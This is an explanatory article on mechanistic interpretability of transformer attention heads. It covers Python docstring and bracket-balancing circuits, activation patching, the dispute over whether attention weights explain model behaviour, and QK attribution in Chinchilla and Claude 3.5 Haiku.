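In terms of the score formula, let $M_{1.4}$ and $M_{2.0}$ be the OV matrices of the two earlier heads, and let $e(\text{size})$ be the starting vector of "size". Leaving out normalisation, the earlier heads' attention weights and everything else in the two streams, the part of the score that singles out "files" is proportional to

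$$\big(M_{1.4}\, e(\text{size})\big)^\top\, W_{QK}\, \big(M_{2.0} M_{1.4}\, e(\text{size})\big)$$

The left-hand bracket is what head 1.4 wrote at the final "param", and the right-hand bracket is what head 2.0 wrote at "files". The word "files" doesn't appear in the expression, but it affects what the movers copy once they attend to that position. *Docstring official*, a page of documentation for the AutoCircuit software library, lists the circuit's connections in the same way: head 1.4 feeds the movers' queries, head 2.0 feeds their keys, and the token "files" feeds their values.

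A picture of the attention pattern labels each column with the token at that position, which hides any information the position has picked up from other tokens. Head 3.0 attends to the position labelled "files" because of the information that position carries about "size", but a researcher looking at the picture might naturally guess that the head recognises "files" as the answer. The picture for head 2.0 is even less helpful, since it shows attention to a comma, which a researcher might dismiss as punctuation. Patching the residual stream with activations from prompts that change other tokens can reveal what a position contributes, which may be unrelated to its label.

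Replacing activations also distinguishes information the model uses from information that is merely present. Heimersheim and Janiak point out that the residual stream at "size" almost always contains the identity of "size", even in the last layers. A classifier trained to detect the word would probably find it there at every layer. But after layer 2, replacing the stream at "size" no longer affects the answer, because the model now relies on the copy at "files".

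The same method shows why the induction head doesn't produce the wrong answer. On its own, induction at the final "param" would predict "size", the word that followed "param" last time, but here the later heads use "size" to search the definition. In GPT-2 small, too, induction heads contribute to the choice between names by influencing where later heads attend.

### One head in two roles

Head 1.4 therefore acts as a previous-token head at the comma and as an induction head at the final "param". It could have been doing the same thing in both places, so Heimersheim and Janiak tested it on short prompts consisting of a start marker, a chosen token, three random words, and the chosen token again. From the last token, an induction head should attend to the first of the three words, and a previous-token head to the third.

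| Chosen token | Where head 1.4 attends from its second occurrence |
|---|---|
| "param", or a new line with six spaces | the first random word, like an induction head |
| comma | mostly itself and the last few tokens |
| equals sign | the last few tokens, with less on itself |
| most other words, such as "lemon" | only the start marker |

The head's behaviour depends strongly, but not entirely, on the current token. When the researchers replaced the third word with an equals sign, so that the prompt ended in an equals sign and a comma, the head switched from its usual behaviour at commas to induction. They think this may help with definitions that give arguments default values, such as `size=None`, where the token just before the comma is not the argument's name. They didn't find out how the head switches.

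This is a problem for methods that classify heads by a single score. On most ordinary words, head 1.4 attends only to the start marker, so a prefix-matching test on random tokens would probably miss its role as an induction head, even though the docstring circuit depends on that role. A later section covers how often heads in larger models have several functions.

### Editing the attention pattern

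For three other heads, Heimersheim and Janiak changed the attention weights directly and let the rest of the model run. Each head then combines the same vectors as before, but in different proportions. This edit doesn't need a second prompt, and it can test a specific claim about the attention pattern, such as whether it matters which of two words a head attends to.

#### Head 0.4 and the order of the lines

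Both "load" and "size" follow a "param" in the docstring, so simple induction would give them equal attention. Head 1.4 attends much more to "size", which is on the more recent line. It seems to make little direct use of the positional vectors that the model adds to each token at the start. When the researchers swapped these vectors between "load" and "size" in the input to head 1.4, its attention barely changed. Swapping them for the whole line made little difference either.

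The causal mask is another source of information about position. Head 0.4 gives roughly the same attention score to every token. If the scores were exactly equal, the softmax would divide its attention evenly, and at position $i$ (counting from zero) each visible token would get a weight of

$$\frac{1}{i+1}$$

This is 0.040 at position 24 and 0.032 at position 30. The weight on the start marker, for example, would then indicate how far into the prompt a token is, even though the head's scores don't depend on position.

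To test this, Heimersheim and Janiak swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at the docstring's "load" and "size". Head 1.4 then switched from attending more to "size" to attending more to "load". The result ruled out a plausible explanation and supported a less obvious one. Head 0.4's attention is diffuse, so a researcher looking at its pattern alone might easily have concluded that the head was doing nothing.

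#### Head 0.5 and copies of the same word

Head 0.5 often attends from a word to earlier copies of it, like the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small. It matters to the circuit, since patching it at some positions changes the logit difference by up to 1.1. But when the researchers made every token attend only to itself in this head, the logit difference fell by less than 0.1.

As in Redwood Research's study of induction, it hardly matters which copy of a word a layer-0 head attends to. The head mainly adds a transformed version of the current word, which later heads read alongside the original.

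Patching the whole head shows that the model needs its output, but the model hardly needs the head's attention to other positions, as editing the pattern shows. The pattern and the patching result alone would have seemed to support the idea that the model solves the task by detecting repeated words. About three quarters of the small remaining effect comes from the docstring's "size", where head 0.5 influences the keys of head 1.4.

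#### Head 1.2 and the weight on the start marker

Head 1.2 also attends to repeated words. At an argument in the docstring, it divides its attention between that word, its copy in the definition, and the start marker. Heimersheim and Janiak moved attention among these three and found that only the amount on the start marker mattered, not how the head divided the rest between the two copies.

The amount of attention a word places on the start marker signals to later heads whether the word is a repeat. An argument in the definition has no earlier copy, so more attention is left for the start marker. In the docstring, the argument's two copies take some of that attention. The researchers propose that this signal enters the argument movers' keys and reduces their attention to the docstring's "size", which the model might otherwise wrongly predict. When they varied the attention from that position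 to the start marker, the movers' attention to "size" changed.

Patching head 1.2 at the arguments in the docstring has only a small effect, though, lowering the logit difference by 0.12. The result is mainly interesting because it complicates the usual reading of attention sinks. Attention to the first token often means that a head has no relevant token to attend to, but later heads can still use the amount of attention the first token receives.

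### Patching in both directions

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from noising. A reader of the post asked whether denoising would give the same results, and Heimersheim and Janiak answered that each method misses some heads. Denoising one head at a time misses the heads in an AND circuit, where the model needs both, and noising misses the heads in an OR circuit, where either is enough.

The match between the final "param" and "files" is close to an AND circuit. Suppose a corrupted prompt replaced "size" with one random word in the definition and a different one in the docstring. Restoring head 1.4's output at the final "param" would make the movers look for "size", but the position of "files" would still record a different word. Restoring head 2.0's output at "files" would leave the movers looking for the wrong word. Denoising one head at a time would therefore miss both heads, but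 noising would find them.

Heimersheim and Janiak's corruptions avoid much of this problem because they change either the definition or the docstring, but not both. If only the docstring is wrong, restoring the search for "size" should be enough. The extra arguments help in a similar way with the OR case. On the short prompts, following the order and counting lines could each produce "files", so corrupting one mechanism might have had little effect. The researchers ran their experiments in both directions and showed the plots that contained all the information.

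Even when denoising works, it may find only the end of a circuit. In a later guide, Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron's output fixes the answer, because it was computed from clean inputs, but restoring the head alone has no effect. Noising finds both the head and the neuron. Similarly, restoring both argument movers' outputs could recover the right docstring argument without revealing the heads that determine where they attend.

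The choice of replacement words can also mislead. Induction at the final "param" requires a previous-token head. None of Heimersheim and Janiak's three corruptions affects "param", so they had to change that word to find the head. They first replaced it with "arg" and got confusing results, because the model treats "param" specially. The attention patterns and a further patching experiment pointed to head 0.2, but the researchers were less confident about this head than about the others.

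### Testing the eight heads together

As a final check, the researchers kept only heads 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6, and replaced the outputs of the other 24 with outputs from corrupted prompts.

| Heads left intact | Right argument chosen |
|---|---|
| Chance | 17% |
| The eight heads | 42% |
| The eight heads and 1.0 | 48% |
| The eight heads and 0.1, 1.0 and 2.3 | 58% |
| All 32 heads | 56% |
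| All except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The eight heads recover about 64% of the model's advantage over chance. This is good evidence that they account for much of the model's performance, but it leaves a substantial part unexplained. The last row shows that accuracy can exceed 56%. Some heads make the model worse at this task, so a circuit could match the model's accuracy by leaving out a helpful head and a harmful one. Heads 1.0 and 2.3 seem to matter only when the researchers disable the heads outside the circuit, which makes it hard to say what these two heads do in the intact model.

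The check also tests only the list of heads. *Docstring official* points out that the researchers patched whole heads, not the specific connections between them. If head 2.0 affected the answer by some route other than the movers' keys, the eight heads would still score 42%. Heimersheim and Janiak acknowledged this and suggested causal scrubbing as a stricter test.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) later ran other tests on the circuit, treating it as a set of connections. The circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits with 30% of the model's connections. It also passed the test for unnecessary connections, though removing a few still had little effect. However, the circuit and the full model did not perform equally well on individual prompts, and the rest of the model still contained information relevant to the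 task after the circuit was removed.

The method of ablation makes a large difference too, a general problem that *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes. Zhang and colleagues tested the eight heads on 10,000 docstring prompts and compared the circuit's choice among 14 candidate names with the model's:

| Replacement for the other heads | Average score (full model = 1) | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
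|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Outputs from individual corrupted prompts | 0.765 | 47.2% | 38.9% |

With averages, the circuit's mean score is almost identical to the model's, yet the circuit gives a different answer on nearly a quarter of the prompts the model gets right and almost two thirds of those it gets wrong. The model was wrong on 3,536 of these prompts, so errors are a large part of its behaviour. With individual prompts, agreement is more even between the model's correct answers and its errors, but mostly because the circuit reproduces far fewer of the correct answers.

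Despite these gaps, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used this circuit and other published ones to evaluate automatic methods, comparing the connections the methods found with the published ones. The list of connections for the docstring circuit leaves out heads 0.2 and 0.4, which Heimersheim and Janiak consider essential. The outputs of these heads hardly change when only the argument names change, so the usual corrupted prompts don't reveal them. An automatic method that found these heads would score worse for including them.

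The main open question about the circuit is how head 1.4 switches between its two roles. The roles of several smaller heads are also unclear, including 2.2, whose removal improves performance. The experiments also don't explain why the movers copy the word two places after "size" in the definition rather than the word two places after "size" in the docstring. Copying the docstring word would be equally wrong in the clean and corrupted runs, so comparing the two runs can't show how the model avoids it.

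It is also unclear why the similar three-layer model failed, since the circuit needs only three layers of heads acting in sequence. Nanda suggested that the smaller model may have lacked capacity or training data, as only about 4 billion of its 22 billion training tokens were Python code. Heimersheim and Janiak later found that three-layer models with MLPs can do the task, and had some initial success finding similar circuits in such models.

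## Bracket strings: different attention patterns for the same algorithm

Several algorithms could have completed the Python docstrings, so Heimersheim and Janiak had to design special prompts to distinguish between the algorithms. Balanced brackets are a more controlled case because the correct algorithm is known in advance. Researchers can train small transformers on the task and check how much they can infer about what a model has learned from its attention patterns.

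When a string has only one kind of bracket, counting is enough to check whether it is balanced. The count runs from right to left, adding 1 for each closing bracket and subtracting 1 for each opening one. The string is balanced if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. Both strings in the table have two opening and two closing brackets, but the second fails at position 4, the first position read, because the count falls below zero there.

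| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count for `(())` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of opening brackets from here to the end | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Count for `())(` | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Share of opening brackets from here to the end | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The share of opening brackets works as well as the count. It is exactly 1/2 when the count is zero, and above 1/2 when the count is negative.

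### A classifier that counts

Redwood Research studied a transformer with three layers of two heads each, which labels strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It has no causal mask, so its heads can also attend to later positions. The model's output comes from the residual stream at position 0, which holds only a start marker, so the attention heads have to move all information about the brackets to that position. On randomly generated strings, the model is right 99.99% of the time.

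From each position, head 0.0 spreads its attention roughly evenly over that position and everything to its right. This looks like a head with nothing to look for. From an opening bracket, its weights depend only on the position and the length of the string, so they would be the same if every other bracket were reversed. The information about the brackets comes from the OV circuit, which writes one vector for an opening bracket and an almost exactly opposite one for a closing bracket. If $p_i$ is the share of opening brackets from position $i$ to the end, the head's output is approximately

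$$p_i\, v_{\text{open}} + (1-p_i)\, v_{\text{close}}$$

The even attention therefore computes an average, and the average contains the running count.

The researchers proposed that the first two MLPs turn these shares into yes-or-no results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then bring the result for the whole string, which shows whether the totals are equal, from position 1 to position 0. Head 2.1 checks whether the count goes wrong at any position, mostly by attending to positions where it does.

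The heads' direct contributions to the verdict fitted this division of labour only roughly. Head 2.0 should have missed strings that start with an opening bracket and have as many closing brackets as opening ones but go wrong later, yet it classified about half of them as unbalanced. Some evidence suggests that head 1.1 detects some of these failures and writes that information to position 1, where head 2.0 reads it.

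Redwood Research then tested the hypothesis with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. For example, head 2.1's output on one string could be replaced with its output on any other string that gives the same result on the running-count test. Scores run from 0%, which is the loss of 4.30 when the model's outputs are shuffled among strings, to 100%, which is the original model's loss of 0.0003.

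| Hypothesis | Loss | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare totals, and head 2.1 checks the running count | 0.52 | 88% |
| 2. As 1, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% |
| 3. As 2, with heads 1.0 and 2.0 relying on head 0.0's output at position 1 | 0.55 | 88% |
| 4. As 2, with head 2.1 checking each position separately | 0.97 | 77% |
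| 5. As 4, allowing for head 0.0's uneven attention | 0.68 | 84% |
| 6. Versions 3 and 5 together | 1.22 | 72% |

Version 1 scored 88%, but the researchers couldn't tell from the score that it lacked the check on the first bracket. They found the omission by looking at the strings on which head 2.0 behaved unexpectedly. Version 5 corrects their simplified reading of the attention pattern by including the weight, though small, that head 0.0 gives to brackets on its left.

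The percentages are hard to interpret. In version 3, replacing head 0.0's output with its output on a random string still recovered 84%, so specifying what that head contributes accounts for only 4 of the 88 points. Version 6 recovered 72%, but its loss of 1.22 is worse than the 0.57 of a model that always predicts a 26% chance that a string is balanced, the actual share in the data. This is partly because the scrubbed model still assigns very high probabilities to its wrong answers. Its accuracy is 82%, which is better than the 74% from calling every string unbalanced.

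### Several kinds of bracket

Counting fails when there is more than one kind of bracket. In `([)]`, each kind is balanced separately, but the pairs cross. The standard solution uses a stack, a list in which only the top item can be read or removed. Each opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and each closing bracket removes the top item, which must be of the same kind. After `[()`, the stack holds only `[`, so the next bracket can be `]` or a new opening bracket, but not `)`.

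In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that predict the next bracket in such strings. They call a method "myopic" if it examines one component of a model at a time. An obvious attention pattern to look for is a head that attends from the last token to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, the top of the stack. Ebrahimi and colleagues had reported heads like this in 2020, and in 2021 Yao and colleagues showed mathematically how a transformer could use them. Wen and colleagues asked whether a model that solves the task needs this pattern, and whether training usually produces it.

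### The balance condition

The main theorem concerns two-layer models. The first layer's output at each position depends only on the kind of bracket and its depth, the number of brackets still open. The second layer has one attention head. The model normalises the head's output, adds it to the residual stream, and passes the result to an MLP.

The theorem starts from the observation that a matched pair has no effect on what may come next. Take a destination with a closing bracket $c$ that leaves at least one bracket open. Let $a$ be an opening bracket somewhere earlier and $b$ its partner, with attention scores $s_{ca}$ and $s_{cb}$, and let $v_a$ and $v_b$ be the vectors the head writes for them, with their means subtracted. Normalising the output cancels the denominator of the softmax, so the pair contributes

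$$e^{s_{ca}}\, v_a + e^{s_{cb}}\, v_b$$

Wen and colleagues prove that this sum must be zero in a model that predicts optimally on strings of every length. Inserting the same pair into a string repeatedly doesn't change which brackets may come next. But if the sum weren't zero, the pair's contribution would grow with each insertion until normalisation left almost nothing else in the head's output. The MLP would then have no information about which bracket is still open, and the prediction would fail.

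For the sum to be zero, the two vectors must point in opposite directions, and the scores must make up for any difference in their lengths:

$$s_{ca} - s_{cb} = \ln \frac{\lVert v_b \rVert}{\lVert v_a \rVert}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $c$. The head's preference for an opening bracket over its partner must therefore be the same from every such closing bracket. With $x$ for the first layer's outputs, and $c$ and $c'$ for any two of these closing brackets, this is the balance condition:

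$$(x_c - x_{c'})^\top\, W_{QK}\, (x_a - x_b) = 0$$

The condition is necessary as long as the head writes a nonzero vector for every bracket. It is also sufficient in the sense that, if the first layer's vectors are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), some value matrix and six-layer MLP make the model optimal.

### Why the pattern remains nearly free

The balance condition restricts only how the scores differ within a matched pair. One pair can get far more attention than another, and an opening bracket can get more or less than its partner if their value vectors compensate. The table shows two invented heads that satisfy the condition when attending from the last token of `[()`; it omits the start marker. The vectors $g$ and $r$ stand for an open square bracket and an open round bracket.

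| Token | Head A: weight | Head A: writes | Head B: weight | Head B: writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | 1/3 | $g$ | 1/9 | $g$ |
| `(` | 1/3 | $r$ | 6/9 | $r$ |
| `)` | 1/3 | $-r$ | 2/9 | $-3r$ |
| Total | | $g/3$ | | $g/9$ |

After normalisation, the two outputs are identical and contain only the square bracket. Head B puts two thirds of its attention on a round bracket that has no effect on the result. A researcher who saw only Head B's attention pattern would probably conclude that the head had failed to track the nesting.

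Head A attends evenly to everything. Wen and colleagues prove that a model can solve the whole task with even attention in both layers and no positional information except from the causal mask and the start marker. The first layer works out the depth by averaging opening and closing brackets, much as head 0.0 does in Redwood Research's classifier. In the second layer, matched pairs cancel, leaving a sum with a separate direction for each bracket that is still open. The MLP then picks out the deepest one, a step that a stack-like head would perform with its attention. When the researchers fixed the attention to be even and trained the rest of the model, accuracy was above 99%.

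A model trained on strings of limited length need not cancel matched pairs exactly, but a second theorem shows that what remains of a pair must be small. The limit on this remainder shrinks proportionally as the training strings get longer. In the usual GPT layout, where the model adds the head's output to the stream before normalising, a similar condition is necessary but no longer sufficient, because the head's output shrinks as strings get longer.

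### Patterns across training runs

The theorem shows that many solutions exist, but training might still favour the stack-like one. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of four. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their second-layer attention patterns were not stack-like. The patterns also varied between models that differed only in their random starting weights.

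The researchers measured this variation by summing the squared differences between two models' attention weights on the same string, then averaging over 40 starting points. The average was 2.20 with positional encodings and 2.27 without, close to the 2.85 for patterns of random numbers. Three-layer models were tested slightly differently. Their first layer attended almost evenly in every run, but their third-layer patterns differed by 24 to 26, compared with 3.33 for random patterns. Trained heads can differ more than random patterns do because random patterns spread attention fairly evenly, while two trained heads can each concentrate on a different place.

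However, the variation almost disappeared in one version of the models that the theorem describes. When the first layer supplied only each bracket's kind and depth, in the simplest encoding, the average difference fell to 0.24. Wen and colleagues suggest that the restricted design narrows what training can produce. Changing the encoding or the learning rate still produced visibly different patterns, but the wide variation between random starts came from ordinary models, where the first layer can also pass on other information.

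The trained models also may not all have learned the same algorithm. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training, their accuracy was far from perfect, so what they had learned works at the training length but isn't a general solution. Models that came closer to the balance condition tended to do better on long strings, although this relationship didn't appear when the researchers trained on incomplete strings. In both cases, models did better on long strings when the researchers penalized them during training for changing a prediction after matched pairs were added to the front of a string.

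Neat attention patterns can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy its input, which it did with over 96% accuracy. One layer attended to particular kinds of bracket and another to closing brackets, as though the model were parsing the string. But copying doesn't require parsing or even attending to other positions, because the residual stream at each position already contains the token to copy. In another such model, some heads attended to closing brackets and others to the current position, and only the second pattern fits the task.

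### Inferences the theorem allows

Wen and colleagues extend the argument from attention patterns to weights. They prove that if a random transformer is large enough, setting some of its weights to zero can make it approximate any given smaller one. As a result, for any single weight matrix, there are two pruned versions of the large model that share that matrix but compute different functions. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces such pairs.

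Both results concern what a researcher can conclude from one part of a model. The attention weights in the table above are ambiguous because they don't include the vectors that the heads write. With those vectors, a researcher can see that the round brackets cancel, and with the MLP's weights as well, could in principle work out the whole computation. Wen and colleagues state that their results don't contradict attempts to understand the circuit of a particular model.

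Interventions also avoid the ambiguity. Suppose a researcher changed the matched pair in `[()` from round to square brackets. Most of head B's attention is on that pair, but its normalised output would stay the same if its vectors cancel for square pairs too. Changing the unmatched `[` to `(` would alter the output, even though that bracket gets only a ninth of the attention. From these two results, the researcher could tell which bracket affects the output without assuming what the attention pattern should look like.

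In larger models, the answer may not depend on any single head. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examined bracket errors in language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters and found many attention heads and MLP neurons that each promote an answer independently. Some are right across a wide range of inputs, while others are less reliable. Errors occur when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones, and strengthening the reliable ones substantially improved performance. Even a perfect description of one of these heads may therefore not be enough to predict the model's output.

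### The older dispute over attention weights

Wen and colleagues' theorem formalizes an objection from 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce the same predictions. Their main models were recurrent networks, not transformers. These networks read a text one word at a time and had a single attention layer on top. In the same year, Serrano and Smith reported that removing the inputs with the most attention often had little effect on a model's output.

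Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, also using recurrent networks. They objected, among other things, that Jain and Wallace had chosen alternative weights separately for each input, without showing that a trained model would produce them. The bracket experiments meet this objection for one simple task, because each of the differing patterns comes from a complete trained model.

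In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a way to make attention weights more informative, which they applied to transformers, including Google's BERT. They multiplied each weight by the length of the vector that the head writes for that source position:

$$A_{ij}\, \lVert W_{OV}\, x_j \rVert$$

This corrects for cases where a head attends strongly to a token but writes almost nothing. In BERT, for example, heads often give large weights to the markers that separate sentences, but the vectors there are short. But the measure ignores the vectors' directions, so it can't detect when they cancel. If $g$ and $r$ have the same length, it scores each round bracket in head B six times as high as the square one, although the two round brackets together contribute nothing. Under the balance condition, the two brackets of any matched pair always get equal scores.

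Whether a head is important can also depend on how researchers test it. Wen and colleagues point to two earlier studies with seemingly opposite results. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads and left the rest of the model unchanged, the most important heads usually had no clear interpretation. When Voita and colleagues trained models to work with fewer heads, most of the surviving heads had a clear interpretation. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the results differ because the other heads can adapt only in the second case. After such retraining, however, the surviving heads may no longer do what they did in the original model.

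In their January 2026 review, Kadem and Zheng treat the dispute as largely resolved in favour of testing attention patterns by intervention. They credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with separating whether an explanation seems plausible to people from whether it is faithful to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg then turned faithfulness into testable criteria in 2020. Under these criteria, removing the components that are important according to an explanation should damage performance, removing the others should not, and models that behave identically should get the same explanation. Kadem and Zheng note that the first two criteria assume that components act independently, an assumption that backup heads violate.

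The third criterion rules out attention patterns as explanations of the bracket models because the patterns can differ even when the outputs are the same. But this criterion is poorly suited to questions about algorithms. If one model finds the open bracket with its attention and another finds it with its MLP, a correct explanation of how each works should be different, even if both models give the same answer on every string.

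## Names, multiple choice and yes-or-no questions: explaining why a head attends where it does

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", and researchers find a head at the last token that attends to the label "B" and copies it. Patching might confirm every part of this account, but the researchers would still know only that the model answered "B" because it attended to "B". They wouldn't know how it chose "B" over the other options, which is the difficult part of the task.

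Wang and colleagues explained the name movers' attention in GPT-2 small by patching earlier heads into the name movers' queries, which took a lot of work with specially designed prompts. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe several attempts at Anthropic to break attention into simpler parts. They concluded that the core remaining problem was explaining why models attend where they do, and gave multiple choice as an example.

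### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had already studied this task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 heads. They used exam-style questions with four options labelled (A) to (D). Each prompt ended with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter.

Choosing the letter is a separate skill from knowing the answer. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers instead compared the probabilities it assigned to the text of each option. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% with letters. Lieberum and colleagues studied only how this larger model gets from the right option to its letter.

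Researchers used direct logit attribution to find 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) that supplied 80% of the positive contributions to the correct letter. Patching in all 45 recovered most of the model's performance. The researchers used the name "correct letter" heads for those that attended from the last token to the label of the correct option. Other heads spread their attention evenly over all four labels, attended to one particular letter regardless of which answer was right, or attended to the last few tokens of the prompt.

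The correct letter heads can't identify the correct option from the labels alone. Each label comes before its option's text, so the causal mask keeps the residual stream at "B" from containing anything about what option B says. Path patching into the heads' queries showed that much of the information in them comes from "content gatherer" heads, chiefly 24.18, which attend from the last token to the end of the correct option's text. (Merullo and colleagues later used the same name for heads in GPT-2 medium.) This doesn't explain why the content gatherers attend to the correct text. Lieberum and colleagues speculated that these heads match a compressed version of the question to each option, but didn't test it.

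Researchers examined how a correct letter head's query picks out a label. After they subtracted the average query and the average key, three dimensions captured 65 to 80% of the remaining variation. Attention computed from these three dimensions worked as well as the original. The keys for the four labels formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each correct answer pointed towards the matching corner. Finding three dimensions is not very informative in itself, since four points around a common centre never need more than three.

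Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second item". If so, the heads should work with other labels too.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | Little change |
| Random capital letters as labels | Patching the three-dimensional attention recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 as labels | The model did the task poorly, and the heads didn't seem to contribute |

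When the labels were numbers, the heads barely attended to them. When the labels were random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the usual directions but were less distinct from the average. So the heads seem to use both a general sense of list position and something specific to A, B, C and D. The researchers called their results mixed. They had no explanation for why, when B was the correct answer, patching almost any of the 45 components individually made the correct letter less likely.

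### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced a more direct way to explain an attention score, called QK attribution. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, which lets them write the stream as a sum of interpretable features, a constant bias, and an error that the autoencoder fails to capture. For a destination $i$ and a source $j$:

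$$x_i = \sum_m q_m f_m + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n k_n f_n + b + \varepsilon_j$$

Each $f$ is a feature's direction, and $q_m$ and $k_n$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions. The attention score is linear in each stream, so it splits into one term for every pair:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{m,n} q_m k_n\, f_m^\top W_{QK} f_n \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

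If the model normalises the streams first, researchers use a linear approximation of that step so that the terms still add up to the score. They can then list the terms by size and look at what the features in the largest ones represent.

The table shows an invented example in which a head at the last token of a question attends to the end of option B, the correct answer. "Everything else" includes the errors.

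| Query side | Key: "correct answer" | Key: "a year" | Key: everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About to answer a multiple-choice question" | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Bias | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Everything else | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

Suppose options A and C have the same features as B except for "correct answer". Without the first column, they score 0.5 each. If the start marker scores 3 and other tokens are negligible, option B gets an attention weight of 0.70, the start marker 0.26, and A and C 0.02 each. The attention pattern would show only the 0.70, but a researcher can see from the table that the head attends to B mainly because B is marked as correct and the model is about to answer. The bias row also shows that the head tends somewhat to attend to correct answers whatever is at the destination.

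### Finding the heads to explain

A large model has thousands of heads, so researchers also need to know which ones matter on a given prompt. Anthropic's earlier work used attribution graphs, diagrams that show how much each active feature contributes to later features and the output. To keep these contributions linear, the researchers froze the attention patterns, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment. So a graph could show a link from one token to another without showing which heads carried it.

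Kamath and colleagues divide each link among the heads. For a source feature with strength $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a target feature with strength $a_t$ and direction $v_t$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$A^{(h)}_{ts}\; a_s\, a_t\; v_t^\top\, W_{OV}^{(h)}\, v_s$$

Here $A^{(h)}_{ts}$ is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The loading works like direct logit attribution by source token, with a feature in place of the answer's logit. A head gets a high loading only if it attends to the source position and its OV circuit turns the source feature into something close to the target feature. If the features are in adjacent layers, the loadings of all the heads add up to the part of the link that attention carries.

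If the features are many layers apart, the information could travel through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore need an autoencoder at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer. The drawback is that contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may be hard to interpret or apply only to the prompt under study.

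### "Aunt Sally"

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph had a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer, as expected from induction, but it didn't show why the model attended to that name.

In the heads with high loadings, the query at the second "Aunt" matched features at "Sally" both for names in general and for names of aunts or uncles specifically. To test the second match, the researchers reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where they entered the QK circuits of a chosen set of heads, between about 3% and 10% of the model's total. These heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it, but the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts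 instead.

The researchers had to change so many heads probably because other heads compensate for the edited ones, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't editing, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the same effect.

An earlier head attends from "Sally" to "Aunt" and supplies the information that "Sally" is an aunt's name. QK attribution traced most of this head's score to a match between a first name at the destination and a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the source. In the simple account of induction, a previous-token head would fill this role. The head may also use position, which the method doesn't measure.

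In a longer prompt, where the model repeats the name "Aunt Mary Sue", two separate matches occurred in the same heads. A feature for "Mary" at the destination matched one for "the token after Mary" at the source, as in ordinary induction. Features for the name of an aunt or uncle also matched each other. The two kinds of feature interacted little, so several independent matches can lead a head to attend to the same token.

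Similar attention can also have a different result. When Haiku completes the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is", a few heads turn features for "small" into features for "large". Their queries contain features for "opposite", and their keys contain features for adjectives. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features in the queries, the model predicted French words close in meaning to "small".

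### The World War II question

The multiple-choice question is what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the heads that carry the letter to the last token, a "correct answer" feature on the key side interacts with a query feature that *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes as signalling that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The query bias also contributes, as in the invented table.

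Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation by reducing the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B and adding it to those of option A or option C. The model's answer changed to the option that received the feature. This is much stronger evidence than the attention pattern, because the experiment changes the proposed reason for attending and tests a prediction about which wrong answer the model will give.

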